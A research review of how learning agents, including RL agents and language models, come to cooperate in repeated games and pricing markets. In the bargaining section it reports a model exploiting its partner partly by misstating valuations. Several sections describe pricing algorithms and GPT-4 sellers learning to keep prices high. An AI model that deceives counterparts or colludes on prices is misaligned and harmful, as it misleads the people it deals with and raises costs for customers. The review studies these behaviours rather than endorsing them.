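Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the separate class of ordinary learners. They trained small recurrent networks on games of 100 rounds, half against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies with random chances of cooperating after each outcome. The agents are not told which opponent they face, so they have to infer it from the moves so far and adjust within the game, which is called in-context adaptation.

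Weis and colleagues tested whether an agent that adapts within a game can be extorted during that game. They froze the weights of an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorting agents trained together, they pushed each other towards cooperation, first within games and then through changes to their weights.

Removing either part of the set-up led to mutual defection. Agents that never met the fixed strategies had no reason to learn to adapt, and those given a description of their opponent at the start didn't need to infer its strategy. These comparisons, each over ten random starts, are good evidence that adaptation within the game matters for cooperation.

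Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and with predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict the whole course of play and then simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. Agents using either method reached cooperation in the mixed pool. But when A2C agents that had already learned to extort trained in pairs, some cooperated at first and later returned to defection.

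After preliminary training on 200,000 games between random strategies, the predictive agents trained for 30 phases of 20,000 games, or 60 million rounds in total. At phase 8, after about 16 million rounds, they were still learning to cooperate with each other. The A2C agents were at a similar stage after 70,000 updates. The 16 million rounds and 70,000 updates are only lower limits on the time to cooperation, but they are closer to it than total training budgets are.

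The result is more surprising because the game has a fixed length of 100 rounds. Strategic players who knew the length would defect in every round, by backward induction. Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks behave much as they would in an endless game. An agent that plans 15 rounds ahead also can't take the last round into account for most of the game. These limits may help the agents cooperate.

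### Populations and partner choice

Lerer and Peysakhovich caution that their negative result concerns pairs that learn together. In an evolving population of defectors, a few tit-for-tat players lose only one round to each defector and gain over many rounds when they meet each other, so the strategy can spread. A pair of gradient learners has no such group of successful cooperators.

Partner choice could change the result even for purely selfish gradient learners. None of the experiments above included it, but a small calculation shows how the direction of learning can reverse. Suppose agents from a large population meet for a single round, so that no partner can retaliate. After a defection, everyone refuses to play with the defector in the next round, and it earns 0 for that round. An agent that cooperates with probability *x* then plays in a fraction 1/(2 − *x*) of rounds. If the others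 cooperate with probability *p*, its average payoff is

(1 − x + 3p)/(2 − x).

The slope of this payoff with respect to *x* is (3*p* − 1)/(2 − *x*)², which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. A population that starts at 0.5 therefore learns to cooperate, whereas a fixed pair with no memory learns to defect from the same starting point. Below 1/3 the population also learns to defect, because an agent loses little by missing a game with a likely defector. The result requires that agents can recognize recent defectors and that being excluded is worse than playing.

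### Language models trained on dilemmas

Piche and colleagues tested whether the habits language models learn from human text keep them from learning to defect. They took several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and trained each against itself with a form of policy gradient common in language-model training. They named the moves A and B and removed any mention of the prisoner's dilemma. All the models began with rewards above those of mutual defection, but their rewards drifted down towards that level.

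Piche and colleagues then applied Advantage Alignment, an opponent-aware method that avoids LOLA's heavy computation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. The method adds to the agent's own advantage a term proportional to

(other agent's advantage now) × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages).

A term in the training objective rewards moves that help the other agent when the learner has been doing well, and moves that hurt the other agent when the learner has been doing badly. The learner therefore acquires a strategy something like tit for tat. Training requires access to the other agent's rewards, but the trained agent can play without it.

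In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 earned 2.96 per round with this method and 1.0 without the extra term. It cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors after losing the first round. However, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs became unstable after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text.

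Another test used a bargaining game in which each player sends a message before proposing how to divide some coins. After about 50 training steps, a Qwen model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning began to exploit a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. It did this partly by misstating which player valued the coins more. The Advantage Alignment model answered greed with greed, so a new selfish learner trained against it could not exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. Such a partner had also changed what selfish learners learned in the Coins game.

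### Two clocks

Fixed pairs of ordinary policy-gradient learners mostly fail to reach cooperation, and more training usually makes them defect more. This can happen even when the agents start out fairly cooperative, as the language models did. Slow Bush-Mosteller learners, by contrast, eventually cooperate if they play long enough.

Opponent-aware agents can learn to cooperate, but training them can take tens of millions of rounds or more. Once trained, an agent may cooperate from the first round of play, as the language model trained with Advantage Alignment did. It then cooperates as soon as two strategic players who have already settled on tit for tat. The agent learned to do this through long training, whereas a strategic player might choose tit for tat by reasoning.

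Some of these agents also become partly strategic. The predictive agents of Weis and colleagues simulate future rounds before they move, with a short horizon and an imperfect model of the other player. A LOLA agent anticipates the other player's response only during training. Afterwards, its policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Like the simpler learners, it would respond to a fall in δ only after further training changed those probabilities.

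## Language-model agents that adapt during play, 2023 to 2026

A language model in everyday use differs from the agents described so far because its weights are usually fixed during play, so it has no learning rate. It starts with habits from training, and in each round it receives a prompt that describes the game and lists some or all of the moves so far. The model can still change its behaviour in response to that record, which is called in-context adaptation, but the change is lost once the record is gone.

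Slow learning would therefore have to show in the moves themselves, with two models cooperating little at first and then more over many rounds. Researchers have seldom seen this. Many pairs cooperate from the first round or hardly at all, and their rate of cooperation changes little afterwards.

### What the record of play can do

The length of the record a model sees can act like a learning rate. Suppose a model cooperates as often as its partner does in that record, and the partner cooperates for the first time after ten defections. If the model sees all eleven rounds, its cooperation rate rises from 0 to 9%. If it sees only the last two, the rate rises to 50%. The model with the longer record reacts less to each new move, much as a Roth-Erev learner does after long experience. Real models may not weigh all rounds equally, so this is only a rough guide.

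Cooperation can also change gradually when no agent learns from experience. Suppose every agent in a group sees only the last round and cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.6*x*, where *x* is the share of its neighbours that cooperated. If 70% cooperate at first, the average falls to about 52%, 41%, 35% and 31% in the next four rounds and levels off at 25%. Every agent follows the same rule throughout, even though the decline looks like learning. To detect a change in the rule, researchers have to compare how agents respond to the same recent moves early and late in a game.

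### Three explanations of high cooperation

A model may cooperate because training made it cooperative towards anyone it meets. It may instead have recognised a famous game, since its training text is likely to include many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and the success of tit for tat. Or it may have adapted to its partner. Two copies of one model that cooperate from the first round give no clue as to which is right, because neither ever has a defection to react to. Other tests can help:

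| Test | Cooperative habit | Recognised game | Adaptation to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names for the moves and a new story | Cooperation stays high | Cooperation may change | Moves still depend on the partner |
| Payoffs that make the usual move a mistake | The habit continues | The remembered move continues | Moves change as results come in |
| A partner that always defects | The model keeps cooperating | The model uses a textbook reply | Cooperation falls |
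| A start in mutual defection | Cooperation begins at once | Depends on the remembered strategy | Any rise takes time |
| Hundreds of rounds | No trend | No trend, except perhaps near the end | A trend, or a shift when the partner changes |

The tests are imperfect because a model may recognise the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 under any names. The explanations can also overlap. A model that has learned tit for tat from its training text responds to its partner by following a remembered rule, so it adapts within a single round rather than learning slowly.

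### The first tests, with older models

In an early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the summary by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *The Memory Curse*, the main result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma was that the models could cooperate but often became unforgiving after a defection.

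GPT-4 did worse in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People typically learn to take turns, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. The researchers then prompted the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, to connect its predictions with its actions.

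Nicolò Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello (2025) ran longer games, of 100 rounds, in *Nicer than Humans*. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and seldom retaliated against a partner who defected only occasionally. Llama 3 exploited its partners unless they always cooperated. The models' cooperation did not respond to δ, and *CoopEval* (2026) reports the same for newer models. A strategic player, by contrast, would respond if δ fell far enough.

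### Habits that depend on the prompt

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models. In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and most models played 30 games. Nine models cooperated in at least 83% of their moves, one in 73%, one in 7% and one in 0%. None fell within the range of 20% to 50% that Bin Tareaf takes from experiments with people.

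Five of the twelve models cooperated in every round, so their play showed no adaptation. Only three cooperated less as the ten rounds went on, as people typically do. A Roth-Erev learner in the same game cooperated 42% of the time, within the human range, although it has no built-in information about people or games.

Prompt changes that left the payoffs and the partner the same sharply reduced how often some models cooperated. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1, so these models may partly have been choosing whichever action was listed first. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, from every move to almost none.

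Bin Tareaf also looked for signs of memorised behaviour. Three of ten models defected in the final round even though the game gave them no reason to. This looks more like defecting in the last round from memory than responding to the payoffs.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small high-school study, used the payoffs of the running example. It had five open models play 100-round games and disguised the game by labelling cooperation Blue and defection Yellow. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, while Gemma cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

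The colours make it less likely that Qwen cooperated because it had recognised the game's name. But the published prompt lists Blue first, and Bin Tareaf's result shows how much the order of options can matter. The prompt also describes the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow", which may have discouraged the models from adapting. Gao and Raffo seem to have run only one game per model and condition, so small differences between their figures mean little.

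### A human experiment with models in the participants' places

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, replaced the human players in an earlier network experiment with language models. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. A player earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

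The models chose between green and brown. In each round they saw the round number, their own last move and payoff, and their neighbours' last moves and payoffs. The researchers compared nine open-weight models on the lattice. They chose a version of Llama 4 for all the main comparisons because its average cooperation was closest to that of people.

The table gives the average share of cooperative moves, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets. In the reshuffled condition, the players' neighbours changed every round.

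| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular network, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular network, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

At the group level, the models behaved fairly similarly to people. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled, as it had among people, and the shape of the fixed network made little difference. However, the match on the lattice is weak evidence because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had chosen the model that closely matched the human data there. On the irregular network, reshuffling reduced cooperation among people but raised it among the models.

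Individuals matched less well, with people differing much more from one another than the simulated players did, especially on the lattice. The researchers also built a comparison group whose members all cooperated at random with the same probability, the human average. On the fixed irregular network, this group's distribution was closer to the human one than Llama 4's was.

The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. After a defection on the lattice, the relation between a player's next move and its neighbours' cooperation was the opposite of that seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the models with players who chose at random made some results more like people's, but did not remove this mismatch.

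The models saw only the last round, so they cannot have relied on a long history with their neighbours. The early decline in cooperation could come from a fixed rule, as in the example of agents who cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.6*x*, or from a response to the round number. The colour labels reduce the chance that the models recognised the game. But the prompt told the models that their neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this changed the models' behaviour substantially.

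### Contributing when there is nothing to gain

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in a group game that separates habit from response more clearly. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability *p*.

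If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The two amounts are equal at *p* = 1/2, so the group does better by contributing nothing when the risk is below 1/2. At *p* = 0, contributing costs the player money without benefiting anyone.

The first two columns of results show the average contribution per player at zero risk. The last column shows how much a model playing with five partners that always gave 4 contributed after the pool had reached its target.

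| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, told that only its own payoff matters | After the target was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 16.2 |

Four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at other levels of risk. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk but about a fair share at every positive risk. In the original experiment, half of the human groups met the target when the risk was 0.9, but none did when it was 0.1.

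The original prompt named the type of game, said that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted at an equal split. Removing the hint did not reduce any model's contributions at the risks tested, and with neutral wording the models still made most of their zero-risk contributions. They therefore did not need the game's name to contribute. They could still work out an equal split, since 120 units divided among six players over ten rounds is 2 units per player per round. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered had a much larger effect at zero risk, except on Grok.

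In another test, one model played alongside five scripted partners. It made the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best reply was the fair share. The paper's title still overstates the result slightly. For four of the models, partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with three kinds of partner, while risk and its interaction with partner type accounted for at most 5%. Claude and Gemini also nearly stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. They adapted to the record within ten rounds, but not in the way that would have earned them the most.

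Some of the waste may have come from arithmetic errors, because the models had to add up the pool themselves. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes its share even at low risk, but neither risk aversion nor arithmetic errors explain why it contributes at zero risk.

When asked separately which course of action paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. This weakens one argument in Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which reports tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the game and did not merely recall it. Their evidence is that many of the situations were new, the models had distinct styles, and the models' written explanations fitted their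 opponents. The new situations are the strongest evidence of the three. Distinct styles could come from differences in training, and a model can give a sound explanation that has little influence on its move.

### Strategies written before play

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) with GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by having them write strategies in advance. For each of three kinds of prompt, every model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. A model from the same provider then turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. A program can respond to its opponent, as tit for tat does, but the language model takes no part in the match and so has no chance to adapt in context.

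Zúñiga Bolívar used the average payoffs in an evolutionary simulation with 12 agents, in which successful attitudes spread until only one remained, and ran it 500 times for each condition. Starting with four agents of each attitude and no errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, the neutral attitude won slightly more often.

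The instructions asked for cooperative strategies, so these wins show how well such strategies performed, not how often a model would choose them. The neutral strategies better reflect the models' habits. With the direct prompt, they cooperated with each other in 88% of moves for GPT-5.4 Mini and in almost all moves for the other three models. When another prompt disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, the cooperative attitude still won most often for all four models, in 43% to 48% of runs. Cooperation therefore did not depend on openly describing the situation as a game.

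The closest this study comes to starting from mutual defection is a population with eight aggressive agents out of 12. Cooperation could recover when there were no errors. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies, which the model had criticized and rewritten, started with a 17% share and took over in 46% of runs. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the aggressive attitude, which started with a 67% share, won in 52% to 77% of runs across all models and prompts. These populations changed because successful agents replaced others, and no individual agent learned to cooperate.

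### Responses to partners and stakes

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models against four fixed partners, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each. Two partners used extortion strategies like those described earlier, and two were generous. They compared how often a model cooperated with each kind of partner. They also measured the model's chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation minus its chance after the partner had exploited it. On this measure, tit for tat would score 1 and a player who always cooperates would score 0.

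Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate, so a partner could exploit them. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, tended to favour the immediate payoff, like the partially rational players with short horizons described at the start. A brief reminder to maximize the total payoff across rounds made several of them reciprocate more. The reminder gave them no additional experience of the partner, which suggests that slow learning was not why they had reciprocated less.

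Adaptation can reduce cooperation. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played several partners with fixed strategies. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds but not the name of the game or the partner's strategy. In one game, the model worked out in round 14 that its partner always cooperated, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply. Defecting was the most profitable reply to such a partner. This single example does not show how often models make the same inference.

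Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, changed the stakes while leaving the structure of the game alone. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten rounds with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, or with all four payoffs multiplied by 0.1 or 10. The grim trigger threshold is 1/2 in every version, because the multiplier cancels out:

(10*k* − 6*k*)/(10*k* − 2*k*) = 1/2.

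A strategic player who cares only about these payoffs should therefore play all three versions alike. The models did not, and they also behaved differently in English and Vietnamese. In a follow-up that Huynh, Pham and colleagues cite, cooperation rose with the stakes. Such changes are hard to explain as adaptation to a partner, since neither the language nor the size of the payoffs contains any information about the partner's strategy.

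In their 2025 study, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues also tried to identify the models' strategies. They trained a classifier on simulated games between known strategies, including tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation, and then applied it to the models' moves. The classifier does the "strategy recognition", so the method does not test whether the models recognised the game. A classifier also cannot separate these three strategies in a game where both players always cooperate, because all three produce the same moves until someone defects.

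The study also labels the moves inconsistently. In its baseline payoff table, Option A is the cooperative move, but the text calls Option B cooperation. If the prompts used that table and the analysis followed the text, the reported rates of cooperation and defection would be reversed.

### When a longer record harms cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the record of past rounds can itself change behaviour. Seven open-weight models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The prompt included the probability of another round, such as 99%, and an instruction to maximize long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

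If each round had a 1% chance of ending the game, fewer than one game in 100 would have reached round 500. However, the reported 378,000 reasoning traces equal one per round for 500 rounds in each of the 756 main runs. The games therefore seem to have run all 500 rounds regardless of the stated chance of stopping.

GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its moves in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but in only 20.6% when it could see 80. Across all four games, cooperation declined as models saw more past rounds in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The evidence for the prisoner's dilemma alone is weaker, because Liu, Li and colleagues list the other six models as consistently cooperative in that game, though they say elsewhere that cooperation by one of these, Mistral-7B, declined in all four games.

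Replacing the record with an equally long invented history of cooperation tested whether the record's length or its content mattered. Cooperation recovered substantially. The models were responding to the moves they were shown, since a fixed habit or recognition of the game would have produced the same behavior under the same rules.

A long record might harm cooperation because it is more likely to contain an accidental defection. If two cooperative players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, a record of two rounds has about a 96% chance of containing no defections, while a record of 80 rounds has only a 20% chance. If players retaliate whenever they see a defection, their retaliation also enters the record and can keep the conflict going. Liu, Li and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They also found that cooperation often declined less when the models did not write out their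 reasoning first.

A longer record of play can make it harder for language-model agents to return to cooperation after a defection, whereas slow Bush-Mosteller pairs need a long run of luck to reach cooperation. The reported averages cover whole runs, so they do not show how many rounds a typical recovery takes.

### How much the studies reveal about speed

Ten-round games remain common. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses them for GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Such games can show how a model plays at first and whether it reacts quickly, but they will miss most slow changes. If a pair had a 2% chance of escaping mutual defection in each round, only 18% of pairs would escape within ten rounds, compared with 87% within 100.

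Slightly longer games have shown steady cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), players who could message each other cooperated in an average of 89% to 95% of moves in each block of rounds in a 15-round game. The prompt did not specify when the game would end. The messages may have helped the players cooperate. Cooperation was high from the start, so the result provides no evidence of gradual learning.

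*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that penalties generally fell over the rounds when Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large played a repeated dilemma between attackers and defenders, and interprets this as growing cooperation. The downward trend alone does not show when cooperation became lasting, or whether the models changed how they responded to the same moves.

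Jung and colleagues measure how quickly cooperation unravels rather than how quickly it forms. In groups of five, every pair plays ten rounds, and the researchers record when each player first defects. They repeat this over several episodes, giving the players anonymous totals of earlier moves. If first defections came earlier with each episode, the players might be learning backward induction from these totals.

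None of these studies reports how many rounds a pair of fixed-weight models needs to move from mutual defection to lasting cooperation. Researchers could test this directly by giving both models a record of ten rounds of mutual defection, letting them play another 500, and counting the rounds until both had cooperated 50 times in a row. Repeating the test with different payoffs, and with the two actions relabeled and reordered, would help to distinguish adaptation from recognition of the game and from a preference for the action listed first. The results would have to include pairs that never reached 50 rounds of cooperation in a row.

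## What the speed of convergence means for deployed agents

How long deployed learning agents take to cooperate depends on how many rounds they need and how often they interact. The table converts round counts from earlier experiments into days or years for the fast and slow Bush-Mosteller pairs and for the Barfuss and Meylahn learners that needed about a million rounds.

| Rounds | Result by then | One round a second | One an hour | One a day |
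|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Nearly all fast pairs cooperate | Under 9 minutes | 21 days | 1.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | High level of cooperation | 12 days | 114 years | 2,700 years |
| 2,097,152 | Slow pairs still not cooperating | 24 days | 239 years | 5,700 years |

Programs that trade every second complete a million rounds in about 12 days, but agents that agree on a delivery once a day would need more than 2,700 years.

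### Agents that don't stay together long enough

Deployed agents rarely run undisturbed for as long as simulated ones. Suppose an operator replaces its agents every 90 days. A pair then has 90 rounds at one round a day, 2,160 at one an hour and about 7.8 million at one a second. The fast learners, which need 512 rounds, would have time to reach cooperation at one round an hour but not at one a day. The slow learners would almost certainly not reach it even at one a second. They would spend the whole 90 days near their self-correcting equilibrium, earning far less than they would from steady cooperation.

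Interruptions can also come at random. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each round that someone updates, replaces or re-pairs one of the agents, about 60% of pairs stay together for 512 rounds, and almost none for 50,000. Similarly, a learner's neighbour on Flache and Hegselmann's grid could move away before the two had locked in.

How much an interruption sets back learning depends on where the agent stores what it has learned. A Q-learner has to start again if its table is erased. If it keeps the table but meets a new partner, its estimates may be wrong for that partner. A language model with fixed weights doesn't converge during deployment. Updating the model can change how it plays from the next round, so measurements of the old version may not apply to the new one.

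### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Pricing is the best-documented case. Two sellers earn more if both charge high prices than if both charge low ones, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Cooperation between them means keeping prices high, which is collusion and harms their customers.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested pairs of Q-learners on this problem. In each period, each learner saw both prices from the previous period and chose one of 15 prices, so it had a table of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. On a scale from 0% for profits at competitive prices to 100% for monopoly profits, trained pairs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded. If the running example's payoffs of 1 and 3 are the ends of this scale, 85% corresponds to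 2.7 per round.

A pair of learners counted as having converged once neither one's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Convergence took about 400,000 periods with little exploration and several million with a lot. At the middle settings it took 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years if the learners set prices hourly and about eight years if they set them every five minutes.

Those figures depend heavily on how quickly the researchers chose to phase out random experimentation. At the middle settings, the chance of a random price after *t* periods was e^(−0.00001*t*), which falls to about one in 5,000 by period 850,000. A learner can hardly settle while its rival is still experimenting, so phasing out experimentation faster would have led to earlier convergence but poorer learning. Profits also began to rise early, so buyers could have been paying more long before the strategies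 stabilized at around period 850,000.

The pricing algorithms recovered from a price cut far faster than they learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period, then let both return to their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in response, which made the defection unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. If the algorithms set one price an hour, they might take a century to learn to collude but less than a day to recover from a price cut.

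### New partners and new entrants

Firms could avoid the long wait by training their algorithms in simulation first, since each of these sessions took only a few seconds of computing time. But when Calvano and colleagues matched converged algorithms with new rivals and switched off exploration, the average profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%. Most of what the algorithms had learned therefore applied only to their original rival.

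The new pairs adapted in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, though they ended with somewhat lower profits. Training in simulation therefore helps, but for a pair that first needed 850,000 hourly periods, a tenth of that would still be nearly ten years.

Collusion was disrupted more by a competitor that entered and left the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods, than by any other change tested. The profit gain fell below 60%, and many defections went unpunished or were punished too mildly to deter them. Adding a permanent third firm reduced the gain only to 64%. Frequent changes of partner may protect buyers in a market like this, but they would be a problem where cooperation is wanted.

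### Objections to the Q-learning result

Firms may not set prices with anything like these algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing. It also cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, which agrees with what Barfuss and Meylahn found in the prisoner's dilemma.

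Other algorithms can lead to competition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) proves that large classes of learning algorithms relevant to pricing converge to the competitive equilibrium. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that algorithms learn much faster, and usually end up at competitive prices, if in every period they also estimate what each of their other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms which update one price at a time do learn genuine collusion, provided they explore at random.

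The outcome also depends on what the algorithms can observe. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) analyses algorithms that choose how much to produce. If they see only the previous period's price, they can learn the competitive outcome. With certain richer records of past play, they never learn it and may learn to collude. These long-run results don't show how many periods learning takes, but they imply that a firm could change the outcome by changing the data its software receives, without changing the learning rate.

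### A faster algorithm

Q-learning is slow partly because each experience changes only one entry in its table of value estimates. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces the table with neural networks trained with soft actor-critic. When such an agent learns that a price was profitable, it also revises its estimates for similar prices. It explores more where it is less confident.

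Frick's agents maximize their average profit and have no discount factor, which avoids a problem that arises when rounds are converted into hours. A discount factor (δ) of 0.95 per round is common in this literature, but if rounds are an hour apart, it gives tomorrow's profit only 29% of the weight of today's. A firm that discounts by 5% a year would need an hourly δ of about 0.999994, and Q-learning works badly when δ is that close to 1.

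Frick ran 100 pairs for 50,000 periods, or 5.7 years at one period an hour. By the end, 36% of the one-period defections tested were unprofitable because the rival punished them. The 50,000 periods are not directly comparable with the Q-learners' 850,000, because Frick stopped every run at a fixed point, whereas the Q-learners had to keep the same strategy for 100,000 periods, twice the length of Frick's whole run.

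The outcomes also differ, with an average profit gain of about 30%, compared with 85% in the main Q-learning experiment and the 40% that sellers would get by setting prices at random. The share of unprofitable defections is hard to interpret as progress towards collusion, since it was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, and then fell to 29% before rising again. Better evidence for collusion is that agents in the successful pairs responded to a price cut with one of their own and then gradually raised prices together.

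A different neural-network method reached profit gains above 80% in only about 5,000 periods, or about seven months at one period an hour. But those agents kept their prices high whatever the rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them without being punished. The prices are just as high for buyers, though they probably wouldn't last once one of the firms noticed it could undercut the other.

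### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they treated sudden changes in how a station set its prices as signs of adoption. Because a station might adopt the software in response to conditions in its own market, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations.

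In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in markets with two gas stations rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software and did not change when only one did. This pattern fits reduced competition better than improved demand forecasting, which should have helped a single adopter too.

The increase came after a delay. econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), a blog summary, puts the delay at about a year, and Frick puts it at a couple of years. Frick also reports that prices in these markets changed about once an hour, so the delay spanned roughly 8,800 to 17,500 price changes, or about 1% to 2% of what the Q-learners needed.

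| Study | Periods | What the figure measures | Time at one period an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 850,000 | Until strategies had not changed for 100,000 periods | 97 years |
| Frick | 50,000 | Fixed length of the run | 5.7 years |
| Assad and colleagues | About 8,800 to 17,500 | Delay between adoption and higher margins | 1 to 2 years |

The petrol stations' software did not necessarily learn better. A supplier whose software sets prices at a thousand stations collects a thousand hours of experience every hour, and it may have trained the software on past data before selling it. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If competing stations bought the same product, its design could have raised margins without any learned punishment. Managers could also have taken a year to trust the software's higher prices. Clark and Ershov,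 who co-wrote the study, say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models as sellers. Their agents, based on GPT-4, reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods. At one period an hour, that is about two weeks. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

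This is by far the shortest time in any of the pricing studies, but it excludes what the model learned in training, just as counts of laboratory rounds exclude most of what people already know. The result also comes from an old model, and because wording affects behavior, it is risky to predict how a seller with a different prompt would behave.

### Mechanisms that make waiting unnecessary

An operator who wants agents to cooperate can change the game so that they have less to learn. *CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of doing this in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. It tested every combination of six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

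Besides repeated play with the same partner, the researchers tested reputation, mediation and contracts. Under reputation, partners change every round and each agent sees its new partner's record. A mediator follows a plan that everyone has seen and plays for any agent that delegates its move. A contract requires players to pay each other depending on their moves. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

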